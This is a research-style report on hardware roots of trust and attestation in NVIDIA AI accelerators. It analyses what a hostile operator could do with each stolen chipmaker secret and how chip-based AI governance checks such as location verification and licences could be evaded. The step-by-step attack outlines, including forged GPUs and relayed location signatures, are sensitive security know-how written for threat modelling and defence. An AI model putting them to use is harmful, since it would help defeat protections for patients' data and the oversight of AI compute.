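# Compromise of chipmakers as a threat to hardware roots of trust in AI accelerators

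## How an AI accelerator proves its identity and its software

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip, fixed at manufacture, that every later security check assumes is correct. AI accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for training and running AI models) use one to run only firmware that their maker approved and to let a remote user confirm which chip is doing the work and what it has loaded. Both functions depend on cryptographic keys that the maker creates, stores and certifies. Someone who stole those keys from the maker, or the design of the circuit that guards them, could attack every system that relies on the chip's signature. No one has publicly confirmed such a theft from an accelerator maker, so any estimate of the danger has to be based on how the chips work and what has happened to similar keys elsewhere.

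Companies that serve language models from rented machines use these proofs to assure customers that the machine's operator cannot read their prompts or copy the model. Asad and Grunseid (2026) have this use in mind in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Proposals for hardware-enabled governance, in which AI chips check or enforce rules on their own use, would rely on the same proofs, because an inspector would have to trust a chip's report about itself.

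Most public detail concerns NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. It was the first GPU to support confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. NVIDIA describes the system mostly at a high level and keeps most of the relevant code closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in much of the missing detail. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted calls to closed libraries and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They could only infer what happens inside the chip, and their sources contradict each other on a few points.

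### Signatures, certificates and hashes

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so signing the hash amounts to signing the file. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner or device. In a certificate chain, a root authority signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs the certificate of a device, and a user who already has the root's public key can check every link. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key made it, whether that was the rightful owner or a thief.

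### Starting from code that nobody can change

When an accelerator powers up, it first runs its boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon. The ROM loads the next piece of firmware and verifies its signature before running it, and that firmware does the same for the next. This process is called secure boot. The maker signs the firmware with a private key, its firmware-signing key. To give the chip a fixed reference for checking the public key, designers usually store that key or its hash in the ROM or in fuses, one-time-programmable bits that can also hold secrets and version counters.

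The H100's security block, the processor and memory that implement the root of trust, is spread over several microcontrollers. Gu and colleagues take the boot order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum. A separate Microchip controller boots first, if the server has one, followed by the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). The Microchip controller and the FSP's own boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware. The driver, which runs on the computer's CPU, then sends the FSP the memory address of the first GSP program, along with the program's hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the program, verifies its signature and lets it run. That program copies the GSP's main firmware into GPU memory, validates it and starts it.

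NVIDIA normally ships the GSP firmware with the driver so that it can update both. These updates make the firmware-signing key harder to protect, because a key that must sign successive releases cannot be kept permanently in secure storage.

According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, the company's GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta V100, which used the AES cipher to do so. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection (disturbing a chip electrically so that it skips a check). Hopper added the on-die root of trust and measured boot, in which the chip checks signatures and also records hashes, called measurements, of what it loads.

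Confidential computing also depends on signed firmware. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft presentation (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), explains that after a reset the firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory, configures a firewall against the host computer, and only then opens the PCIe connection to the CPU. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host normally sees the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 1,042 fields still gave a value, for reasons NVIDIA has not documented. The firewall therefore blocks most of the host's view, but only if the firmware that sets it up is genuine.

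### One attestation from beginning to end

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is and what it has loaded. The verifier is the software or service that checks the statement for the user. Suppose a company wants to run a private model on an H100 in someone else's data centre.

The procedure depends on a device identity key, a private key unique to one chip. NVIDIA says it burns this key into the fuses of each H100 and keeps the matching public key to issue a certificate for it.

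The identity key does not sign the reports. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware during boot and derives a further key pair from the mixture, the attestation key. In outline:

attestation key = KDF(fused secret, hash of firmware)

KDF is a key-derivation function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs and does not let an observer work back to the secret. The identity key then signs a certificate for the new public key. Under this scheme, called layered key derivation, different firmware leads to a different attestation key, so a bug that exposes one version's key does not by itself expose the next version's. This protection fails if the fused secret leaks, because anyone who has it can compute the attestation key for any firmware.

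NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a closely related scheme in more detail for BlueField-3, a network processor. Four certificates exist before the device first boots. NVIDIA provisions the last of these during production and stores it in write-protected memory. At every boot, the chip generates two more certificates and keeps them in volatile memory. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The chip signs the measurements with the private key for the final certificate.

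On the H100 the verifier receives a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's own authority; it signs itself | Driver, replaced by the verifier's local copy |
| Model | The authority for a GPU model | Driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual chips | Driver |
| Device identity | One chip's identity key | GPU |
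| Attestation | The key that signs reports | GPU |

The provisioner is the NVIDIA certificate authority that certifies device identity keys at manufacture. The verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies because a corrupted driver could supply a false root and a false certificate chain beneath it. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, meaning that verifiers should no longer accept them.

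If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report and supplies a fresh random number, which the GPU includes in the report before signing it. An attacker cannot replay a good report recorded earlier, because its number will be wrong. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some component or setting. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, these cover the fuses that control debugging and firmware revocation, the firmware stored on the card, the firmware that the driver loads, and the state of the firewalls. The report also shows whether the GPU started with its protections on, off, or in a developer mode that disables them, so the user need not trust the cloud operator to have chosen the right setting.

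NVIDIA publishes reference measurements for each release of the driver and of the card's stored firmware. These are signed records of the hashes that genuine firmware should produce. The verifier reads the version numbers from the report, downloads the matching records, checks their signatures through a separate certificate chain with its own root, and compares the hashes in the report with those in the records. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

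Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service can arrange this check for customers, publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. It shows that secure boot was on, debugging was disabled, the random number matched and every signature was verified. The certificates for the reference measurements expire in 2027, but the expiry date given for the GPU's own certificate chain is 31 December 9999, so in practice the GPU's identity remains valid unless it is revoked.

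NVIDIA certified the chip and signed both the firmware and the list of correct hashes, so a successful check shows the company only that the chip runs the firmware NVIDIA released. That firmware could still have flaws, which outsiders cannot easily find because most of it is closed source.

The company can now hand over its data. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100 machines on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, describes the usual method. The data sits encrypted on a disk, and a key broker outside the machine holds the decryption key. The broker releases the key only if the protected machine's attestation report passes. NVIDIA documents a similar arrangement with a broker named Trustee, which can pass GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. The owner can refuse to hand over the data at any point before the broker releases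 the key. After that, discovering that the report was false can no longer protect that data.

### Why the CPU has to be in a protected state as well

The user's data passes through a program and a driver on the CPU before it reaches the GPU. If the machine's operator could read the CPU's memory, encryption on the GPU would protect very little. Hopper therefore needs a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the host's software. A confidential virtual machine is one form of trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected region of a processor in which confidential computing takes place. Intel states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE.

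The CPU's protection of the virtual machine's memory also blocks the GPU from reading it. The driver therefore encrypts the data and places it in an ordinary shared buffer, where the GPU can fetch and decrypt it. The driver and GPU negotiate a master secret when they first connect and derive working keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100, and CENSUS independently found the same number. A GPU reset erases them. A thief who broke into the chipmaker could find identity and signing keys there, but not these traffic keys.

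The driver is also the weak point of a GPU-only check. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it, but CENSUS note that the GPU's report gives no assurance about the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the key negotiation while the report still looked normal. Checking the driver requires CPU-side attestation, which measures what the virtual machine started with.

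Someone then has to link the CPU's report to the GPU's. Intel's service verifies the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns one combined result. When CENSUS tried this service on Google Cloud in early 2025, it did not work, so they linked the two reports by hand. They placed a hash of the server's certificate in the CPU's signed report and accepted GPU evidence only over a connection that used that certificate. A customer can also run a verifier locally, but according to Intel, this verifier still fetches reference measurements and revocation status from NVIDIA. A user of one confidential GPU therefore depends on the keys of at least two manufacturers.

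### What changed with Blackwell

Blackwell kept the overall scheme but closed a large gap by encrypting NVLink, the connection NVIDIA GPUs use to exchange data when a big model runs on several of them. In 2023 Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented encrypted NVLink transfers as part of Hopper's design, but Gu and colleagues report that the multi-GPU mode NVIDIA later released for Hopper encrypts only PCIe traffic and leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Asad and Grunseid ran eight Blackwell B200 GPUs with NVLink encryption active. In paired runs on the same machine, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference and by 10 to 13 per cent for training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only performance and assumed the security, but slowdowns this small make wide use plausible.

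Data still passes between a confidential virtual machine and the GPU through shared buffers. NVIDIA and the CPU makers plan to let an attested GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly, and Linux gained initial support for the necessary link encryption in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid's tests in June still used the buffers. Gu and colleagues conclude from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP during boot on Blackwell, a task that belonged to the FSP on Hopper. They read this as a gradual move of early security functions into SEC2.

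### How Intel and AMD certify their processors

CPU makers face the same problem and have solved it differently. In CENSUS's account of Intel's design, each processor has two secrets fused into it. Intel keeps a copy of the first, the root provisioning key, in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. Intel keeps no copy of the second, the root seal key. A protected Intel program on the machine derives the attestation key from the root seal key. The attestation key is then signed with a processor-specific certification key, which Intel's online service certifies. CENSUS argues that Intel can also compute the private half of that certification key and could therefore re-sign an altered report without breaking the chain, though it calls this unlikely. This is an outside firm's reading rather than Intel's own statement, but it shows why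 it matters whether a maker keeps copies of the secrets in its chips.

AMD directly certifies the signing key, which the security processor inside an AMD server chip derives from a fused secret and the version numbers of its firmware. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and firmware version. NVIDIA instead certifies the chip's identity key, and the chip certifies the attestation key.

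### The secrets that the maker holds

An accelerator maker has to protect more than one master key, and the secrets are spread across the company and its suppliers. The locations in the table are inferred from each secret's purpose, and public documents confirm only some of them for NVIDIA's GPUs.

| Secret | Where it originates | Where it does its work |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the security block, including boot code | Design office | In every chip, after passing through fabrication |
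| Firmware-signing key | Signing server | Signing server, at each firmware release |
| Firmware-encryption key | Signing server or design office | Signing server, and inside the chips that decrypt the firmware |
| Device identity keys | Factory, one for each chip | Fuses of that chip |
| Keys of the root and intermediate authorities | Central key service or headquarters | The same place, to certify the authorities below |
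| Provisioning authority's key | Headquarters or factory | Factory, once for each chip |
| Key that signs reference measurements | Signing server | Signing server, at each driver or firmware release |
| Keys that sign verification and revocation answers | Verification service | Online, at each check |

A thief with one chip's identity key could imitate only that chip, while a thief with the provisioning authority's key could certify chips that never existed. Some of these secrets are also more exposed than others. A root authority's key can stay offline for most of its life, but the provisioning authority has to sign a certificate for every unit manufactured, and the verification service has to sign answers at any hour.

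The clearest public description of where NVIDIA keeps such keys covers a related product, the trays that hold its network switches. NVIDIA (2026) places the root key in a central service, the next authority's key at headquarters, and the keys that certify individual devices with provisioning authorities at the manufacturing facilities. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, the certificate list for a newer tray, shows numbered authorities at this lowest level, which is consistent with several working in parallel. The GPU chain has a provisioner in the same position, so its key is probably also kept in or near a factory, though the switch documents do not confirm this.

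It is also unclear how the identity key gets into a GPU. NVIDIA says it burns the private key into fuses, but the key could be generated by the chip, which never reveals it, or by a factory machine that writes it into the chip. In the second case, a copy exists outside the chip at least briefly. For its GB200 switch systems, NVIDIA writes that only the attesting component has its private key. If the same is true of the GPUs, an attacker who broke into NVIDIA would find no database of identity keys and would have to target the authorities that certify the keys or the production line.

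NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 does not explain who can use the firmware-signing key or whether an HSM protects it. The NVIDIA Device Identity Services portal has a section for certificate policies, documents in which certificate authorities usually describe how they protect their keys, but a policy for identity certificates does not have to cover firmware signing.

The location of the secret inside the chip is also uncertain. In the 2023 presentation, the FSP handles attestation, while in NVIDIA's patents SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. That is true for a user deciding whether to trust the GPU. The location matters more to an attacker who wants to extract the key from a chip, and stolen design files would reveal it.

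## What each stolen secret would do to confidential computing

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 in a commercial data centre to run a diagnostic model on its patient records. The company that operates the machine is the attacker. It wants to read the records and has obtained one of NVIDIA's secrets. What it can do next depends on which secret it has. The consequences described here are inferences from the published designs, except where a named source reports them.

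NVIDIA designed its protections to guard against a hostile operator. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker can control the host's operating system and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), tamper with traffic between the CPU and the GPU, write new firmware to the card, and move or remove GPUs. The model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring.

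Even without a stolen key, the operator can learn a little. The driver and the GPU encrypt the content of their commands, but Gu and colleagues found queue positions and other bookkeeping data unencrypted, and the timing of transfers gave some indication of their size. An operator could use this to follow the hospital's activity and perhaps to repeat or drop commands, but not to read a patient's record.

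Before the hospital releases the decryption key for its records, its verifier checks the report's signature and random number, the certificate chain, the measurements, secure boot and debugging. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also requires the firmware identifier in the certificate to match the report. Another field gives the overall result as true or false. Intel recommends it to Trust Authority customers as the main field to test when they attest several GPUs at once, so a hospital may check only that field.

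### One chip or the whole fleet

Each chip has its own device identity key, so NVIDIA can respond to the theft of one by revoking a single certificate. Most of the other secrets are fleet-wide. Firmware signed with the stolen firmware-signing key would pass the signature check on every GPU that accepts that key, and every verifier that trusts the provisioning authority would accept certificates signed with the authority's stolen key.

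The two kinds also differ in how NVIDIA could recover. It can replace a key on a server and tell verifiers to stop accepting the old one, but it cannot rewrite an identity key burned into a GPU's fuses, so a chip whose identity key is stolen becomes permanently useless for confidential computing. NVIDIA could quickly generate a new firmware-signing key, but GPUs already in data centres would go on accepting the old one unless their design includes a way to retire it.

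### A stolen driver certificate

Operating systems can refuse to load a driver unless a recognised company has signed it. NVIDIA signs its drivers with an ordinary software certificate, unrelated to the keys in its chips. A thief could use that certificate to sign a malicious driver, and the operating system in the hospital's virtual machine would accept it as NVIDIA's.

None of the GPU checks examines the driver, so none passes wrongly in this case. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes compiling and loading a modified kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. The user was surprised that the GPU's measurements still matched the reference values. A malicious driver can therefore pass GPU attestation with or without a stolen certificate.

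The attacker's main difficulty is getting the driver into the hospital's virtual machine. If the hospital uses CPU attestation to compare its entire software image with a known hash, any change to the driver changes the hash, so the check fails even if the driver has a valid NVIDIA signature. CENSUS mentions two Linux mechanisms, IMA and dm-verity, that can include the driver in this check. The certificate helps the attacker only if the hospital accepts whatever NVIDIA appears to have signed, for instance through automatic updates. A malicious driver inside the virtual machine would have access to the records before they are encrypted, so the attacker would need nothing else.

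### Malicious firmware with a valid signature

The firmware-signing key lets the operator change what runs on the GPU itself. The operator can write a malicious image to the card's own storage. It may also be able to replace the firmware that the hospital's driver supplies, since the driver places those images in unprotected system memory for the GPU to fetch, according to Gu and colleagues. Without the key, neither route is much use because the GPU rejects images that lack NVIDIA's signature.

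A thief with NVIDIA's private key can get a malicious program past the signature check at boot. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver supplies the public key for this check. The FSP presumably compares that key with a value in its ROM or fuses, because otherwise anyone could supply their own key. The thief can supply NVIDIA's real public key along with a valid signature, so the malicious program passes both checks and starts.

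Whether the hospital notices depends on which program the attacker replaced. In measured boot, the code that loads a program records the program's hash before running it. A malicious program can record false hashes for whatever it loads afterwards, but its own hash has already been recorded. The H100 keeps these records in 64 hardware slots that code can extend but not overwrite. Firmware then reads the slots, assembles the report and signs it, so the slots offer little protection if that firmware is malicious.

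The first program that runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP) loads the GSP's main firmware. If the attacker replaces only the main firmware, the genuine first program hashes the malicious code before starting it. The hash does not match NVIDIA's reference measurement, so the hospital's check fails. This assumes that the main firmware cannot sign a report of its own. The patents that Gu and colleagues studied support this assumption, because they describe a design in which only a separate processor, SEC2, can reach the device identity key.

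Replacing the first GSP program gives the attacker more control, because the replacement can start malicious main firmware and record the genuine firmware's hash for it. But the boot ROM starts before this program and the attestation key depends on the firmware, so the malicious program results in a different key, and that key's certificate contains a different firmware identifier. The hospital gets a negative result whether the report gives the malicious program's true hash, which does not match the reference measurements, or the genuine program's hash, which does not match the certificate.

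That argument holds only if the identifier covers the first GSP program. The certificates of NVIDIA's networking chips contain the hash of the first changeable firmware. NVIDIA repeats that hash in the signed report and publishes a reference value for it. The GPU verifier has a similar check, so the GPUs probably work the same way, though the list of GPU checks does not define what the identifier covers.

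The hardest case is malicious firmware for the FSP or SEC2, which start the chain or produce the report, depending on which account of the H100 is right. The attack would fail if unchangeable code hashed this firmware first and then blocked its access to the fused secret. But if the firmware could use the identity key, it could certify a new attestation key under the genuine firmware's identifier and report the measurements expected of genuine firmware. NVIDIA's public documents don't show which is true. The claim that attestation would catch firmware signed with a stolen key is therefore well supported for the GSP but unproven for the FSP and SEC2.

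The check takes place after the GPU has booted but before the hospital releases its records. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset. An operator who passes the check with genuine firmware therefore cannot replace it without a reset, which would erase the traffic keys and end the hospital's session.

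A failed measurement would be the clearest sign of this theft, but only customers who attest their GPUs would see it. An operator could run the malicious firmware only on machines rented to customers who don't, whose only protection is the signature check at boot. The number of GPUs at risk depends on how many models accept the same key, which NVIDIA has not disclosed.

### Debug access

Chipmakers need to examine faulty chips, so many build in a debug port and a credential that unlocks it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA disables JTAG, the usual debug port, while a GPU is in confidential mode. They do not describe the credential, which may be a token that works on one chip or a secret that works on many.

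The hospital's verifier checks whether debugging is on, so it will detect an unlocked GPU if the report is accurate. A report can also record past unlocking. Signed reports from NVIDIA's networking chips contain two bits for each type of debug token. One shows whether the token is in use now, and the other shows whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. NVIDIA's reference value requires all these bits to be zero, so the check would also detect an operator who unlocked the chip, changed something and then removed the token without a reset.

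A reset removes that trace. The attacker could unlock the chip before the hospital rents it, copy whatever secrets the debug port exposes, reset the chip and then offer it as a normal machine. If the port can reach the fused identity secret, the attacker gets the chip's identity key. A careful designer would block that access even in debug mode, and the stolen credential would then gain the attacker little against a hospital that checks attestation. The attack would probably require physical access to each GPU, which an operator has.

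### One identity key, or a database of them

An attacker who has a GPU's identity key no longer needs that GPU. The attacker can generate a new attestation key, certify it with the stolen key, and sign a report with any contents. Researchers have forged reports this way with keys extracted from CPUs. A forged GPU report passes every check because the certificate is genuine, the server gives its status as good, and the attacker can copy the expected measurements from NVIDIA's published records. The attacker must also control the host to present a fake GPU to the hospital's driver.

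Only one chip's identity is exposed, but the thief can use it in any number of places. This reuse also offers the best chance of detection. The verification result includes an identifier for the chip, and the operator of a service that received the same identifier from two data centres at once would have good reason to investigate. A single hospital would see only one GPU, so it couldn't notice the duplicate. If the hospital ran the verifier locally, NVIDIA would receive only requests for certificate status and reference measurements, which reveal less about where the chip is.

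A factory database of identity keys would remove even this weakness. The attacker could use a different key for each victim, or the keys of GPUs it owns and keeps switched off, so no identifier would appear twice. NVIDIA would then have to either keep trusting every chip in the database or revoke them all, including those of innocent customers.

Such a database may not exist, because each GPU may hold the only copy of its private key. NVIDIA says this is true of the components in its GB200 switch systems.

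### A GPU that exists only in software

The provisioning authority's key is more useful to an attacker than any database because it lets them create identities for GPUs that don't exist. The attacker generates a new identity key in software, then uses the stolen key to sign a certificate that describes it as belonging to a genuine H100. The three upper certificates are real and can be obtained from any copy of the driver. The remaining steps are the same as with a stolen identity key.

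The hospital's verifier would handle the false GPU like this:

| Check | Result for the invented GPU |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Passes: a real NVIDIA authority's key signed the identity certificate |
| Revocation status | Uncertain: NVIDIA never issued this certificate |
| Random number and signature | Pass: the software signs the hospital's number with its own key |
| Firmware identifier | Passes: the attacker writes the same value in both places |
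| Measurements | Pass: the attacker copies them from NVIDIA's records |
| Secure boot and debugging | Pass: the attacker sets both fields |

Only the revocation check could stop the attack. NVIDIA's server can return "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and "unknown" would be correct for a certificate that NVIDIA never issued. But the Online Certificate Status Protocol, the standard for these queries, lets a server return "good" for any serial number that has not been revoked, even if no certificate with that number was ever issued. The server also identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so a forged certificate with a real GPU's number would receive the real GPU's status. To detect forgeries, the server would need a list of every certificate the authority had legitimately issued, not just those it had revoked, and would have to compare the whole certificate with its record.

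The false GPU then has to receive the data. The hospital's driver negotiates its traffic keys with whatever device answers, so the attacker's software would hold them all. Imitating an H100 completely would take a lot of work. Gu and colleagues extracted the encodings of 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's development kit to interpret the traffic between driver and GPU, and much of the remaining software is closed source. A simpler design would put the attacker's software in front of a real GPU with its protections off. It would decrypt the hospital's data, copy it and pass the work to the real GPU, which would return correct results at a plausible speed.

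This attack requires control of the host, but not a second key or physical work on a chip. It leaves existing GPUs uncompromised, but verifiers can no longer tell the GPUs certified by that authority from forgeries. If NVIDIA splits production among several authorities, as its switch certificates suggest, it can revoke one without invalidating the chips certified by the others. Until NVIDIA revokes the affected authority, a thief with its key can forge GPUs that any verifier will accept, wherever the customer is. Theft of a key from an authority higher in the chain would be worse, because the thief could create new provisioning authorities.

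An outsider would have difficulty noticing the theft. If NVIDIA's public Device Identity Services portal held every GPU's identity certificate, the hospital could look up the certificate for its GPU and become suspicious when it found none. The published list of GPU checks doesn't include this lookup. NVIDIA is in the best position to discover the theft because it could compare the identifiers that reach its verification service with its production records.

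### False reference measurements and false verdicts

The key that signs reference measurements applies to the whole fleet, but stealing it alone would achieve little. A thief could sign a record that lists the hash of malicious firmware as correct, but the GPU still would not run that firmware without NVIDIA's signature. The attacker would also need the firmware-signing key or a flaw that bypasses secure boot. Either one, combined with the reference-measurement key, would defeat the comparison that protected the hospital from the malicious GSP firmware. The hospital's verifier would also need a certificate whose firmware identifier matched the malicious program, which the GPU would supply itself.

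The attacker also has to get the false record to the verifier, which normally downloads it from NVIDIA. Controlling the host's network is not enough if the verifier uses an encrypted connection and checks that it has reached NVIDIA's server. A customer that keeps local copies of the records, or obtains them from the operator, has less protection.

How many products one key covers depends on how NVIDIA divides signing. For its networking products, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a root authority with a separate authority beneath it for each product, so a thief could not use a key stolen at the product level to sign records for other products' firmware. In Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the certificates for the driver records expire on a different date from those for the records of the card's stored firmware, which suggests that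 at least two keys are in use. False records would be comparatively easy to expose, since anyone who had saved the genuine record for a firmware version could see that the two differed.

A hospital that uses NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service sends the evidence to NVIDIA, which performs these checks and returns a signed token with the results. Someone who stole the key that signs those tokens could forge a token declaring any GPU genuine, including a GPU with a worthless certificate or malicious firmware. The hospital would accept the forged token because it checks only the signature, which would be valid.

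The thief still has to deliver the token to the hospital. This is trivial if the operator collects the verdict and passes it on. If the hospital's virtual machine contacts NVIDIA directly, the thief must also break into that connection. CENSUS warns that a customer who accepts Intel's verdict without comparing it with the original evidence moves the root of trust from the hardware to the service. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service, so wrong verdicts can also occur without a theft.

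A local verifier would ignore the forged token but still depend on NVIDIA's answers about revocation. It sends a random number with each query to ensure that the answer is new. A thief with the key that signs those answers could produce a new "good" response for a revoked certificate, again provided that the thief could intercept the query. Once NVIDIA knew of a theft, it could replace any of these online keys faster than anything in a chip, so the damage would probably not last as long.

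Several current products rely on these checks. Intel's June 2026 documentation covers requests for up to eight H100 or B200 GPUs at once. Intel normally relies on NVIDIA to check the GPU evidence, so it issues no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. *Run Confidential AI Workloads on NVIDIA® H100 Tensor Core GPU*, from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced a preview release for confidential AI work on the H100. As of 2025, this was software for customers to run on their own machines rather than a hosted service.

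### The secrets compared

| Stolen secret | Check that passes wrongly | What else the attacker needs | Reach | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver certificate | The operating system's check of the driver | A way into the hospital's software | Computers that accept the certificate; no chips | A changed hash in CPU attestation |
| Firmware-signing key | The signature check at boot; possibly the measurements too, if the firmware controls reporting | Control of the host | Every GPU that accepts the key | Measurements that do not match |
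| Debug-unlock credential | None, unless debugging exposes the identity key | Probably physical access | One chip at a time, possibly many models | Debug status, until the next reset |
| One device identity key | All GPU checks | Control of the host and a false GPU | One identity, in any number of copies | One identifier in two places |
| Factory database of identity keys | All GPU checks | Control of the host and a false GPU | Every chip in the database | Very little, if the attacker avoids duplicates |
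| Provisioning authority's key | All GPU checks, unless the server recognises certificates it never issued | Control of the host and a false GPU | Unlimited invented GPUs | A certificate missing from NVIDIA's records |
| Reference-measurement key | The signature on the reference record, and so the comparison | Malicious firmware that boots, and a way to deliver the record | Products whose records the key can sign | Two different records for one version |
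| Verification service's key | The signature on the verdict, which replaces the other checks | A false or altered GPU, and a way to deliver the verdict | Every customer of the service | A local check of the original evidence |

### Whether the CPU's protection would contain the harm

The hospital also has a confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the CPU's protections prevent a malicious GPU from reaching parts of the virtual machine's memory that it should not access. In the present design, a GPU can read only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared.

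This protects a good deal, because the false GPU cannot search the virtual machine for the hospital's disk key or for records the hospital has not yet sent for processing.

It does not protect the records that the hospital sends to the GPU. A GPU has to hold its data in plain text to work on it, so the virtual machine must share the traffic keys with the GPU. In the example, the CPU works as intended, but the driver encrypts each patient's record with a key that the attacker also has, and then places the result in shared memory. Most of what is worth stealing from an AI service takes this path, including the model's weights and the users' prompts.

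CPU attestation would not expose the false GPU either. It can show that the hospital's verifier is the genuine program, but that program would accept a certificate signed with the stolen key. Intel's combined result reports the GPU verification result alongside the CPU's evidence but does not test the GPU independently.

A false GPU could also return wrong diagnoses to the hospital, and the virtual machine would accept them as the model's output. It could send malformed replies designed to exploit a flaw in the driver. If the exploit worked, the attacker could reach the memory that the CPU was supposed to protect. NVIDIA's claim about memory access does not cover mistakes in the software that handles the GPU's replies.

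The CPU's protection will be less of a barrier once GPUs can read a virtual machine's private memory directly. The virtual machine would grant that access based on the GPU's attestation, so a forged identity could expose private memory as well as shared buffers. The extent of the exposure would depend on which pages the virtual machine made available. This is mostly a future risk. NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition still specify a shared buffer.

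The GPU's protections also depend on the CPU's. If the attacker had the CPU maker's keys instead, it could present an ordinary virtual machine as a protected one. The hospital would then send its records and their decryption key to the attacker, who could process them on a genuine GPU.

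## What a stolen key would do to governance mechanisms in chips

In the hospital example, the customer wanted to check the GPU, and the machine's operator tried to deceive the customer. In hardware-enabled governance, a government or treaty body wants to know where a chip is or to limit its use. The possible attacker is the chip's owner, who may want to evade the tracking or the limits.

Such an owner is harder to defend against than a dishonest cloud operator. It can spend years examining chips in a laboratory, and it may be a state with its own chip designers and intelligence service. It can also keep its chips offline. A cloud operator needs attestation reports because customers such as hospitals withhold their data without them, but the owner of a smuggled GPU already has its own data and needs nothing from an inspector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey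 of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites a 2024 working paper in which the research organisation RAND found that the H100's security features suit clouds with many tenants and do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

### Location checks

A location check relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so the landmark can calculate how far away the signer could possibly be:

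maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the signer is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because signals travel more slowly in cables and the chip needs time to sign. Several landmarks can narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that setting up several dozen landmarks and maintaining them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

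*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such checks could also help honest owners by letting them prove they had not diverted their chips, which could reduce their paperwork under export controls.

The location check depends on the chip's attestation key and on the device identity key that certifies it. The timing shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. If an owner moves a GPU to a forbidden country, forwarding each random number to it and returning the signature takes too long, even at the speed of light. But if the owner has a copy of the key, a small computer in the approved country can sign the replies on time while the GPU works elsewhere.

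The provisioning authority's key might be less useful against a regulator than it was against the hospital, because the regulator could record each chip's identity certificate at export and reject any others. If the regulator recorded only serial numbers, a thief could certify a new key under the smuggled chip's serial number and keep that key in the approved country.

### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it has a current licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, potentially within a year for chips that already have certain common security features. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its computing performance. RAND compares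 this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

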